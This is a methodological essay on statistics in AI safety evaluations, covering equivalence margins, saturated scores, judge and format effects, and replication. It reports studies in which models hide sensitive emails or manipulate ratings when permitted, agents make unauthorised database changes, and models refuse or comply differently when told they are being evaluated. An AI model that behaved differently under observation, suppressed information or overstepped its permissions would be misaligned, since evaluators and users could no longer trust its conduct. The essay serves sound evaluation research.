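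Kadadekar set the two comparisons aside rather than counting them as failures, because the observed difference was exactly zero. This did no harm here, but it is a bad rule, because a difference of zero can still have a wide interval when the sample is small. Robert Newcombe's method for a difference between two rates combines their Wilson intervals. It gives a 90% interval of ±1.3 points for 200 correct answers out of 200 in both conditions, and ±0.9 for 285 out of 285, so both comparisons would pass with the full question sets. With 20 out of 20 in both conditions, the observed difference is also zero, but the interval is ±12 points. The published screening program accepts as few as 30 responses per condition, where the interval would be ±8. It would be better to replace the faulty interval than to exempt the comparisons where it fails.

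The perfect scores are also suspicious because the main models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and models of that size normally get many questions wrong on both exams. An evaluator should check what the scorer was counting before treating such a result as a ceiling.

The 25 passes are harder to explain. Kadadekar gives a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference the study would usually detect, of 7.4 to 8.3 points. At the conventional 80% power, 7.4 points implies a standard error of about 2.6 and a 90% interval of ±4.3, which is too wide to fit inside a 3-point margin.

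Pairing could resolve the conflict, because both conditions used the same prompts and only prompts whose verdict changed add uncertainty. With strict checking of the draft's proposals, 10 of the 1,404 safety verdicts changed. Even if all ten had changed in the same direction, the safety rate would have moved by only 0.7 points. The stated detectable effect seems to have been calculated for two separate samples, which would ignore the pairing. Pairing supports the pooled result better than it supports the results for small families. With 50 prompts, as in the TruthfulQA set, even if no verdicts changed, the rate could still change by up to 5.8 points on new prompts.

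However, pairing doesn't explain all the passes. In a later experiment, Kadadekar changed the numerical format of the calculations. One model's score on jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safeguards, went from 40.8% to 43.5%, and the result counts as equivalent. This 2.7-point difference is only 0.3 points below the 3-point margin, so a valid test would need a standard error below 0.18 points. Even if every changed verdict went the same way, which is the best case, that would take about 7,900 prompts, and the jailbreak set has 120. The result seems to have passed only because the observed difference was below 3 points, which is not an equivalence test.

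The best evidence in the study doesn't depend on these tests. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. When the main model checked its proposals, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model. The algorithm should produce this result at temperature zero, because the main model accepts only tokens it would have chosen. The identical outputs and the known mechanism are strong evidence that changing the draft model doesn't change the output in this setup. Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures.

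Two of the main models refused 97% and 98% of the harmful requests without a draft. Kadadekar concedes that these results have almost no power, but that is true only for small effects. If a draft halved the odds of refusal, the rate would fall from 98% to 96.1%, which a test with 100 prompts would seldom detect. A collapse towards the harmful draft's 2% would have been obvious. Tests that start from a high refusal rate can therefore rule out a large loss of safety but not a small one.

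Kadadekar also required a second measure, Cohen's *h*, to stay below 0.1, a cutoff chosen after seeing the data. The same change in percentage points produces a larger *h* near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The cutoff therefore allows a change of about 5 points from a baseline near 50%, which is looser than the 3-point margin, but only about 1.5 points near 98%, which is stricter.

### One model at the floor

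In the email-sorting test by Zaman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero, the floor of the scale, under nearly every combination of instructions, incentive and difficulty, even when the instructions allowed it to hide important messages on the sensitive topic. A zero means that the model buried those messages no more often than other important messages. With the same permission, four of the other five models averaged between 0.25 and 0.72. The test can therefore provoke the behaviour, so Claude's zeros are evidence about how Claude behaves.

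These results support the claim that Claude rarely suppresses messages in this test, with some uncertainty because each model had only 36 runs with that permission, using six inboxes. Even if Claude had not suppressed a message in any of the 36 runs, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

The zeros don't show what Claude responds to. Its measured response was 0.000 to the instructions, 0.011 to the incentive and 0.008 to difficulty. Zaman and colleagues predicted that difficulty would not be the main driver in this kind of task, and they count all six models as fitting the pattern. Claude fits because its response to the incentive was 0.003 larger than its response to difficulty, and GPT-5.5 fits by an equally small margin. These two cases are better classed as untested, which leaves four that support the pattern.

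We also can't infer that Claude is insensitive in general just because its email scores didn't depend on the situation. In the bargaining task it overstated its valuation in 11.9% of cases, and in the committee task it responded more strongly to difficulty than any other model.

The committee task also has a problem at the top of the scale. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its favoured candidate 20 out of 20 and comparable rivals 0 out of 20 on every criterion. Zaman and colleagues had extended the rating scale from 10 points to 20 during the pilot, hoping to make room, but the extra points did not help because Gemini still chose the limits.

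A different measure sometimes helps. In bargaining, the main score recorded only whether a model overstated its valuation by more than 10%. The size of the overstatement was much more informative, since only 6% of Claude's false valuations were more than 200 points too high, compared with all of Gemini's.

### Rare damage and idle models

A score of zero may also mean that the evaluator ran the task too few times. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested AI agents using nine models on 20 office tasks, with write access to a simulated company database, for a total of 2,128 runs. A program compared the database before and after each run and counted any unauthorised change as damage.

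In the development runs, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once. They did so in 20% of runs on average, so a single run would miss the problem 80% of the time. Five combinations from models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation produced damage in 57.5% of runs on average, but the registered plan required at least eight combinations for the result to count as confirmation.

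The 80% miss rate is probably too low. A combination entered the calculation only if damage appeared in at least one of eight runs, so none could have a measured miss rate above 7/8. A combination with a true damage rate of 5% would be left out about two times in three. The calculation therefore tends to exclude the rarest damage, which a single run is most likely to miss.

Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and it takes 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. On each of 14 other tasks, Opus caused no damage in eight runs, but an exact 95% interval still allows a true rate of up to 37%. Sixteen runs without damage allow up to 21%. If two models each have eight runs without damage, a claim that their rates differ by less than 5 points is untested.

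The same arithmetic applies to the claim in the title. No combination of model and task produced damage on every run, but only five in the confirmation set produced any damage. Khurdi calculates that up to 45% of damage-producing combinations could therefore still produce damage on every run. Similarly, if all eight of a developer's task families passed, up to 31% of other families could fail, even if the eight were a random sample.

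An agent can also avoid damage by doing nothing useful. For one of the claims in the study, Khurdi registered an engagement minimum on the main task, in which the agent was told to reopen an incident, which it should do, and to advance a change that lacked the required approval, which it should refuse. A model had to pass at least 3 of 16 runs to count as evidence for or against the claim.

This is a sensible safeguard, but 3 out of 16 is a low threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 10% would reach it about one time in five. The minimum also applied only to the main task. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no damage in eight runs of a case-closing task and eight of a price-updating task, but it never passed either. It may have tried and made harmless mistakes, but those 16 runs don't show that it can do the work safely. An engagement minimum for every family would have flagged them.

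### A cluster of low scores

Scores near an end of the scale can be similar without being saturated. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people compare ten models' answers to 62 questions with expert-written reference answers, then converted the ratings to a deviation score from 0% (complete agreement with the reference) to 100% (no agreement).

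Eight models had deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%, which Aledhari and colleagues call a ceiling. All 28 pairs of these models passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, and 24 passed with a 3-point margin. Unlike the perfect exam scores, the deviations varied between questions, so their standard errors were meaningful, and they could have been higher or lower. Claude and Gemini had deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, which shows that the raters could recognise closer answers.

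Pairing matters here too, because the eight models tend to do badly on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.9. Allowing for this, the 90% interval for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT runs from roughly 1.5 to 4.1 points, which passes at a margin of 5 points and fails at 3. If their scores were unrelated, the interval would run from about −1 to +6.5 points and fail at both margins.

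The scale probably still compresses some differences between answers. A deviation of 80% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8 out of 5, so many answers must have received the lowest rating, and some of these may have been much worse than others. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a five-point scale may hide such differences. They also note that a correct answer can receive a low rating because it differs from the reference. The equivalence result is therefore good evidence that average ratings on these questions were similar, but weaker evidence that the answers were similar in quality.

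### Screening families before the main runs

The evaluator can find many saturated families in advance by setting a permitted range for the baseline rate, which should be based on the margin. Suppose the developer wants to catch any scaffold that doubles the odds of an unsafe response. Doubling the odds exceeds a 5-point margin only if the baseline rate is between about 6% and 89%. For the safety-critical family, which has a 2-point margin, the range is about 2% to 96%. Outside these limits, a family could pass even though the scaffold had doubled the odds.

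This screen requires a pilot of perhaps 100 or 200 responses per family. The main runs should measure the baseline again. Otherwise, if a family entered the permitted range because its pilot rate happened to be high, its rate would tend to be lower in the new condition even if the scaffold did nothing.

A baseline within the range doesn't prove that the score will move, so the evaluator can add a *positive control*, a condition that should change the behaviour if the test works. Permission to manipulate was the positive control in the email task. In the developer's case, it could be telling the model to be less cautious. If the baseline is 10% with 800 responses, about 140 more under the control instruction would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. That is few extra responses, but a very strong control can mislead. A score that moves under an extreme instruction may not move when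 the behaviour changes moderately, so the control should produce an effect not much larger than the margin.

It should also use the same items and scoring as the main comparison. Kadadekar cites another team's decoding method, designed to change safety behaviour, which produced a Cohen's *h* between 0.53 and 1.30. Those results came from different models and prompts, so they show that the formula can register a large change, but not that Kadadekar's prompts would reveal one.

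If a family fails the screen, the evaluator can write harder or easier items. This is often the best remedy, but it takes the most work, because someone has to write and check the items and then run them in both conditions. The new items can also change what the family represents. For their debate task, Zaman and colleagues needed claims on which the model jurors were not already certain, and they kept 23 of 133 candidates. They acknowledge that this may have favoured claims that are easy to contest. They also give the permitted range for the jurors' initial belief as 35% to 65% in one place and 15% to 85% in another, which makes the selection harder to judge.

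More runs help when the rate is low but not zero. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power takes about 2,300 responses per condition, while detecting a rise from 50% to 67% takes about 130, although the odds double in both cases. If the prompts are too easy, more runs only make the evaluator more certain that the model handles easy prompts.

Dropping the families that remain saturated can bias the claim. If the evaluator drops every family with a rate of 0% or 100% in either condition, a family in which a scaffold raises the unsafe rate from 40% to 100% will be excluded, even though it is the scaffold's worst result. The evaluator should therefore screen families by their baseline rates only, and should count an exceedance even if the baseline was outside the permitted range. Dropping families also makes it easier to satisfy a rule that every family must pass. If two of eight families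 are saturated, the developer should report six families as tested and two as untested, and should not claim stability across all eight.

Choosing task families because their rates are in the middle limits what evaluators can conclude, even if they drop nothing afterwards. Khurdi designed 16 of the 20 tasks to produce damage in some runs but not others, so that the variation would be measurable. Khurdi acknowledges that the results therefore can't show how common such damage is in the tasks agents meet in ordinary use.

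## Experiments that vary the format, wording or scoring

An evaluator can reach a different verdict on a task family by asking the same questions in another format, even when scores have plenty of room to move in both directions. *Format* here means whether the model picks from listed options or writes its own answer, the wording of the prompt, the syntax that the answer has to follow, and the rule or judge that scores it. A *judge* is a second language model that labels the answers, for example as safe or unsafe. Evaluators usually have several defensible formats to choose from.

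A change of format counts against the claim that a difference is stable only if it shifts the score in one condition more than in the other. If open answers raise the rate of safe responses by 10 points both with and without a scaffold, the difference between the two conditions is the same in either format.

### Choosing the format that passes

Suppose that in one of the developer's ordinary families the scaffold really raises the unsafe rate by 5 points, exactly the margin. The stability claim is then false, and a valid equivalence test passes it at most 5% of the time. But the developer runs the test in five formats, with new responses for each, and reports whichever one passes. If the five results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

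1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

If there is no real difference and each format is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one of 14 independent tests is significant is slightly above 50%. For five independent tests, it is about 23%. But results from one model on the same items are seldom independent, and five scoring rules applied to one set of responses will tend to pass or fail together. The chance for five formats will therefore usually lie between 5% and 23%, and it can never exceed 25%.

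This calculation assumes that the contrast is the same in every format, so that results differ only by chance. If the contrast does differ between formats, more data makes selection easier. A developer whose scaffold adds 8 points in four formats and nothing in the fifth will, with enough responses, pass in the fifth almost every time. The result for that format is correct, but it misleads by implying that the other formats would have given the same answer.

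The claim "In multiple-choice form, the scaffold changes the unsafe rate by less than 5 points" reads the same whether the developer chose the format before or after seeing the data. If they chose it before, the error rate is the stated 5%. If they chose it afterwards, they can collect new data in that format, or apply the Bonferroni correction and run each of the five tests at 1%. Either way, they should report the other four results. A developer claiming the result for all five formats needs no correction, because every format must then pass its test, just as every family must.

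### Multiple choice and open answers

*On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) examined tests that give a machine translation system two versions of a sentence and record which one the system assigns a higher probability. The paper deliberately tested an implausible hypothesis, that English–German systems habitually replace nouns with *Ding* ("thing"). On sentences from human translators, one type of system gave the *Ding* version the higher probability about 5% of the time, although such errors are very rare in the translations these systems produce. The forced choice had produced evidence of a habit that the systems don't have. On machine-translated sentences, which are closer to what the systems would produce, the figure was about 1%.

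Gringras supplemented the main scaffold study with a similar comparison for safety questions. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form, once directly and once through a simple scaffold, which gives 4,400 responses. The scaffold shows the whole question to three worker calls and then combines their answers. The items came from five benchmarks. Two of these, a set of facts about AI and the exam benchmark MMLU, don't test safety and served as controls.

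| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice (% safe or correct) | Open answer (% safe or correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The gaps have different signs, so no single correction converts scores from one format to the other. The gap for AI facts is small, but with only ten items its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15, so format could still matter there.

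The fall on MMLU probably has several causes. A model that doesn't know an answer can guess among four options. If models always guessed blindly in that case, a score of 85.4% would mean they knew about 80.5% of the answers, so guessing could account for up to about 5 of the 9.2 points. Three of the 50 open questions were also faulty because they referred to options the model could no longer see. Without them, the gap for direct calls shrinks from 8.8 points to 6.0.

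The positive gaps combine any change in the models' answers with any difference in strictness between the two scoring methods, so they don't by themselves show that models are safer than multiple-choice tests suggest. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open answers with separate instructions for each benchmark. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between two complete testing procedures, not as changes in underlying safety. Another model audited 30 of the open BBQ answers for Gringras and found none that the judge had passed too leniently, but finding no errors in 30 answers is still consistent with an error rate of 9.5%, about twice the BBQ gap. Blinded human scoring of the open answers would be a better check.

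The two tasks would differ even if the scoring were perfect. The multiple-choice version of a sycophancy question shows the model an option that agrees with the user, while the open version has it compose a reply without seeing such an option. Which version is more relevant depends on how people will use the model, and I don't think either is the true test of sycophancy.

A stability claim depends more on whether the contrasts between models hold when the format changes. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on sycophancy may not. Opus gave non-sycophantic answers 42.1% of the time in multiple choice and 75.0% in open form, while GPT-5.2 went only from 57.1% to 60.0%. Opus was therefore 15.0 points behind GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and 15.0 points ahead in open form. If we cautiously count the two responses to each item as one, this 30-point change is about 2.6 standard errors.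 That is fairly good evidence that format affects the contrast, although this pair is the most extreme of ten and should be tested on new items. The evidence that the sign reverses is weaker, because Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions. The smaller sample of items in the format comparison may explain part of the reversal.

On BBQ, the five models scored from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice and from 97.5% to 100% in open form. A developer who wanted to claim that all five are within 5 points of one another could do so only by choosing the open form, because the scores there are all close to the ceiling.

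The difference between the simple scaffold and direct calls, however, hardly depended on format. In multiple choice, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In open form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The rate of such answers was about 6 points higher in open form, but the scaffold's effect was 0.0 points in multiple choice and −0.5 in open form. These figures pool different kinds of question, and on open-form sycophancy questions alone the rate was 2.6 points lower with the scaffold.

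A scaffold can also change the format without the evaluator noticing. When Gringras traced 150 runs of the map-reduce scaffold, at most five of the inputs at any worker position included the answer options. The final call included the options, but most workers in effect received open questions. Gringras then tested a version that gave the workers the options, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 through ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, a recovery of about 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so it did not isolate the effect of restoring them. Still, for at least some models, much of the apparent harm from delegating the task may come from the changed question.

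### Many analyses of the same responses

After collecting the responses, evaluators still have to decide which benchmarks and models to include, and whether an answer that the scoring program can't read counts as unsafe or is excluded. *Specification curve analysis* lists the defensible choices, repeats the calculation for every combination of them, and shows all the results in order of size.

Gringras's primary curve combines three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two treatments of unreadable answers, giving 18 combinations. For each scaffold, the result is an odds ratio, the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. For map-reduce, all 18 ratios were statistically significant and below 1, ranging from 0.51 to 0.73. An exploratory curve varied nine choices over five models, giving 384 combinations, of which 256 included map-reduce.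 The ratio was below 1 in 249 of these and significantly so in 233. The conclusion that map-reduce lowers the average score therefore does not depend on a single favourable choice of analysis.

The result for the multi-agent scaffold was much less robust under this treatment. The main analysis found that the scaffold slightly reduced safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory combinations showed a significant improvement. A single defensible analysis could therefore have supported either conclusion.

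Agreement across a curve is easy to overrate. The combinations reuse the same responses, so 18 matching results are much weaker evidence than 18 replications. The curve also covers only the choices someone listed. Gringras had planned for 29 kinds of choice, and neither curve covers them all. The primary curve, for instance, does not switch between multiple-choice and open answers.

A specification curve also won't reveal a programming error that affects every combination. In a side test of agent software, Gringras's scoring program searched for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" at the start of long answers for the chosen option. Because one product encouraged long answers and another encouraged one-letter answers, the error widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. The specification curve had shown no sign of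 the error, which Gringras found by reading the answers.

### When the scorer decides

In Yuan's study of preference training, exact-match scoring made it seem that training had destroyed the model's skill at the extraction task, when in fact it had changed how the model wrote section names. At one checkpoint partway through training, mean accuracy over the eight runs was 0.616 when an answer had to match the expected text exactly, and 0.988 when the scorer accepted surface variants such as "1" for the section name "Item 1". In the first run, 69 of the 72 answers that failed exact matching were such variants.

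The strict score matters if the answer goes to software that accepts only "Item 1", and by that measure the model did get much worse. The lenient score is better for testing whether the model can still find the information, which was Yuan's question. Yuan fixed the lenient rule before the confirmatory runs. The same rule still showed the 30-point fall on the router task, so it did not simply inflate the trained model's scores.

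Judges cause subtler trouble, because a judge can be right about nearly every response and still get a contrast wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags a share *a* of the safe responses and misses a share *b* of the unsafe ones. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

When a judge's false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *b* are the same in both conditions, the measured contrast is the true contrast multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* at 5% and *b* at 20%, a true rise from 10% to 16% appears as a rise from 12.5% to 17.0%. The true contrast of 6 points exceeds a 5-point margin, but the measured contrast of 4.5 points does not, even though the judge labels about 93% of the responses correctly.

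Errors that differ between conditions are worse because they can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose a scaffold makes answers longer but leaves the true unsafe rate at 10%. If the extra length leads the judge to wrongly flag 8% of safe answers instead of 5%, the scaffold will seem to raise the unsafe rate by 2.7 percentage points. The evaluator should check the judge against human labels separately in each condition, because overall agreement can't show whether the errors differ between conditions.

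An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. Gringras warns that such rules can mistake wordy reasoning by an agent for partial compliance. Over 11,622 responses, the keyword rule and the judge that replaced it had a Cohen's *kappa* of only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One exploratory finding held under both scorers: unnecessary refusals fell under map-reduce by 15.3 points according to the keyword rule and 13.7 according to the judge. Other results changed when the judge replaced the rule. A measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline requests went from −14.2 points to +3.6, and apparent leaks of harmful information in the scaffold's intermediate steps fell from 39.3% of cases to 4.4%. By Gringras's count, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

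### Telling the model that it is being tested

The wording around a task can affect a model's behaviour as much as the task itself. Several researchers have asked whether models behave differently when a prompt says that it is part of an evaluation. If models do behave differently, a difference measured under test conditions may not hold in ordinary use.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed a way to measure how the framing of a request affects a model's answers and tried it on 20 items. They wrote two paraphrases of each item and put each into three frames, which described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, giving 840 answers per model. A judge labelled the answers without seeing the frame, so the frame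 couldn't influence the judge directly.

The third frame is neutral and provides a baseline for the other two. OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation frame, 55.0% in the live-user frame and 47.5% in the neutral frame. Comparing only the first two would have shown a difference of 4.3 points, but not that both raised refusals, the evaluation frame by 11.8 points and the live-user frame by 7.5. In the version of the model before instruction training, the live-user frame raised refusals by 10.7 points, while the evaluation frame gave about the same rate as the neutral one.

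The paraphrases serve as a baseline, because any rewording can change a model's answers a little. A frame is interesting only if it changes them more than a harmless paraphrase does. Burnat and Davidson specified this comparison but left testing it to a larger study. The pilot averages over the paraphrases, so one unlucky wording has less influence on the results, but it doesn't yet show that the frames have a larger effect than paraphrasing. The pilot also used only one wording of the evaluation frame. Because that wording mentions safety, the models may have been responding to the word "safety" and not to the idea of a test.

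The difference in refusal rates between the evaluation and live-user frames changed sign across models. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 4.3 points more under the evaluation frame, as noted above. The other four instruction-trained models refused less, including Llama-3.1-70B by 7.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 19.6. All four differed significantly from OLMo, but OLMo's own increase was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The refusal results are therefore stronger evidence that the size of the effect varies across models than that its direction does.

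The reversal is better supported for harmful compliance, meaning answers that helped with a harmful request. Evaluation framing lowered it by 3.6 points in OLMo (*p* = 0.02) and raised it by 17.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B. But only six of the 20 items showed any difference for OLMo, and 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers came from one item.

Burnat and Davidson relabelled all 5,040 answers with a second judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and most of the differences between models shrank. OLMo's rate of unsafe answers was still 2.5 points lower under evaluation, but only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly from OLMo. Kappa between the two judges ranged from −0.24 to +0.42, depending on the model. Burnat and Davidson explain that the first judge roughly assesses whether the model helped with the harmful task, while the second assesses whether the text contains unsafe material. An answer can help with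 the task without containing unsafe material, or contain unsafe material without helping.

Only the first judge's labels therefore support the claim that models respond to evaluation framing in different directions. The second judge's labels don't refute it, because a difference that loses significance with 20 items may still exist. Anyone who repeats the claim should say that it concerns help with harmful tasks, as labelled by the first judge.

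Burnat and Davidson used the pilot to forecast how many items a full study would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect:

| Contrast | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Refusal, evaluation against neutral | 103 |
| Refusal, live user against neutral | 274 |
| Harmful compliance, evaluation against live user | 439 |
| Refusal, evaluation against live user | 884 |

They plan to use 480, which covers all but the last, and say they will either add items for that contrast or treat its result as only suggestive. The forecasts may be optimistic, because small pilots often overestimate the effects that stand out in them. If an effect is half as large as in the pilot, detecting it takes about four times as many items, so the 103 would become roughly 410 and the 439 about 1,750. All of these numbers are for detecting a difference, not for an equivalence test.

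A much larger study also found that results depended on the scorer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests in their original wording and in four other framings. They measured the effect of each new framing on each model, 140 effects in all. Of these, 21 were statistically significant when a language model judged the responses, but only one was when a keyword rule was used. The 21 had passed a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those reported, so chance would explain perhaps one of them.

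| Framing | Compliance, judge (%) | Change (points) | Compliance, keyword rule (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0 | | 17.9 | |
| Academic | 18.1 | +0.1 | 18.1 | +0.2 |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2 | −5.8 | 17.3 | −0.6 |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2 | −4.8 | 17.4 | −0.5 |
| Structured deception | 18.1 | +0.1 | 19.6 | +1.7 |

On the original wording, the two scorers agree to within 0.1 points. An evaluator who compared them only there would have concluded that the keyword rule was good enough, and would have missed most of the effect of the "real situation" and "grader" framings. Evaluators also can't assume that keyword rules are the cautious choice. In Gringras's data, the keyword rule showed effects that disappeared when the judge scored the responses, whereas here it missed effects that the judge's scores showed.

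Nayan and colleagues also ran a control with 120 harmless prompts that were identical in both conditions. The rates differed by at most 0.8 points, which shows that the testing software added little noise. The control can't show whether the judge scored harmful requests correctly or whether the framing affected its scores, because the prompts were all harmless and the framing never changed. The effects also varied widely between models, which can't be seen from the averages in the table. Presenting a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B, but by only 0.1 points on average across all 35 models.

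The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of judge. In a separate test, one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, received 2,587 pairs of prompts that described the same task as real or as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. A developer could accurately report either that the hypothetical framing reduces refusals or that it barely changes compliance.

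### Wordings that should make no difference

Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities tested whether a model's choices stayed stable under changes that shouldn't affect a real preference. The model chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. From 50 repetitions at each payment, they estimated the *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that the model treats as equivalent to the gamble. They then varied the response format (multiple choice, free text or JSON), the order of the options, and whether the model saw all eleven payments together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an extra sentence that shouldn't affect the choice.

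For each kind of change, they report the largest difference between certainty equivalents, in tokens. A larger number therefore means a *less* stable model.

| Model | Response format | Order of options | Together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by the paper's own measure, although one sentence in the text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models". The next sentences describe the other models' instability as near zero, so the table is a better guide than that sentence.

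The table also shows the risk of defining format narrowly. With a margin of 0.5 tokens, Opus would seem stable if the evaluator varied only the response format, but unstable if they varied the order of the options or showed the payments together. The 0.431 for response format may be entirely sampling noise. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same prompt, Opus's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens. If that figure applies to the estimates they compared, three formats with no real difference would typically show a range of about 0.5. The 1.459 is too large to explain this way.

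The study's table leaves out the most variable fifth of the results for the rewordings and the extra sentences. This makes sense for describing typical wordings, since the largest difference among 37 versions will often come from one odd case. But it would be a poor way to test the claim that *no* listed wording matters, because it removes the results most likely to contradict that claim.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable largely because they choose by calculating the expected value. Every variation used the same gamble, with an expected value of 10 tokens. A model that calculates this value will give the same answer however the question is presented, so its stability here is little evidence of how it would respond to rewording in a task that involves no calculation.

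### When the claim narrows and when it fails

The evaluator should fix the set of formats before the runs and state whether the claim covers one of them or all. If the claim doesn't mention format and passes in only some of them, the evaluator should narrow it to those. If the claim was explicitly made for every format, the evaluator should reject it when results in any one format are confirmed to exceed the limit.

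To show that the format changes a contrast, a developer has to test the difference between formats directly, because a pass in one format and a failure to pass in another is not enough. Suppose that in an ordinary family the developer measures a contrast of +1 with a judge and +4 with human raters, each with a standard error of 1.5. The first passes at the 5-point margin. The second has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.5, which is inconclusive. If the developer collected separate responses for each format, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.1, so the two formats may not differ at all. The claim is supported for the judge and untested for the human raters.

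A second scoring rule can be applied to existing responses. Its errors will largely match those of the first, so requiring both to pass reduces statistical power only slightly. A second response format requires new runs in both conditions. A developer with a limited budget might therefore use two scoring rules in every family and test a second response format only in the safety-critical families.

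A failure under an invalid format or scorer is not a good reason to reject an otherwise sound claim. For example, a question that asks which of the following is true but lists no options doesn't test knowledge, and neither does a scorer that counts the word "I" as an answer.

The developer can judge whether each format is valid before seeing the results, so that the decision doesn't depend on which side the format helps. To check that the questions still make sense, the developer can ask people to answer a sample of the items in each format. It can also have two people label a sample of responses from each condition, without knowing which condition each response came from, and require every scorer to agree with them to a stated degree. The developer then drops any format that fails these checks.

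Some faults will come to light only afterwards, as Gringras's did. The developer should correct such a fault even if that means departing from the plan, but only if it can be demonstrated from the items or the answers themselves, without appeal to the result. The developer should make the correction in every family and both conditions, and publish the scores from before and after. If the fault can't be repaired, the claim is untested in that format. A strange result in one format doesn't count as a fault of this kind, because we would also expect one if the claim were false.

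## Replications: when a repeat counts as a failure

Suppose the developer has settled the families, formats and scoring rules and published the results. A second team then reruns the evaluation and gets different numbers. Whether this counts against the stability claim depends on what the second team changed and how precisely it measured.

### Four kinds of repeat

| Repeat | What changes | What it can contradict |
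|---|---|---|
| Same items | Only the model's random choices and the date | The reported contrast on those items |
| New items | The test items, within one task family | The claim about that family |
| New family | The kind of task | A claim about tasks beyond the listed families |
| New model | The model or its version | A claim that covers the new model |

Repeating a test on the same items can reveal that the original number was a fluke or that someone ran the test incorrectly. But, as with Yuan's JSON task, the repeat doesn't show how the model would do on other items, and at temperature zero it may nearly duplicate the first run.

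If a claim covers only eight listed task families, a failure in a new family doesn't contradict it. But most readers will draw a broader conclusion from eight passes, and a new family is the right test of that conclusion. The email-sorting task that Zaman and colleagues added to their manipulation study is an example. Similarly, a failure on a new model doesn't contradict a claim about the old model, unless the claim was about models in general.

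### Significant once but not twice

A repeat that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a significant original, though people often count it as a failure. Suppose the original contrast is 12 points and the repeat is 3, each with a standard error of 4. The original is 3 standard errors from zero and the repeat only 0.75. But the two results differ by 9 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so they are 1.6 standard errors apart. A gap at least that large occurs by chance about 11% of the time when nothing has changed. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out in 2006 that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not itself significant.

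Together, the two results still favour a real contrast, with a mean of 7.5 points and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 13.0. If the true contrast is 7.5, an exact repeat with a standard error of 4 would miss significance 53% of the time. The original estimate is also likely to be too high if the evaluator reported it because it was significant. With a true contrast of 8 points and a standard error of 4, the estimates that reach significance average about 11, so we should expect a smaller second result.

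The rule can also count a repeat as a success when it contradicts the original. Suppose a much larger repeat again finds a contrast of 3 points, now with a standard error of 1. The result is significant, but the contrast is only a quarter of the size the original reported.

### Better rules

A *test of the difference* checks directly whether the two results conflict. In the larger repeat, the difference of 9 points has a standard error of 4.1. The results are therefore 2.2 standard errors apart and conflict at the 5% level.

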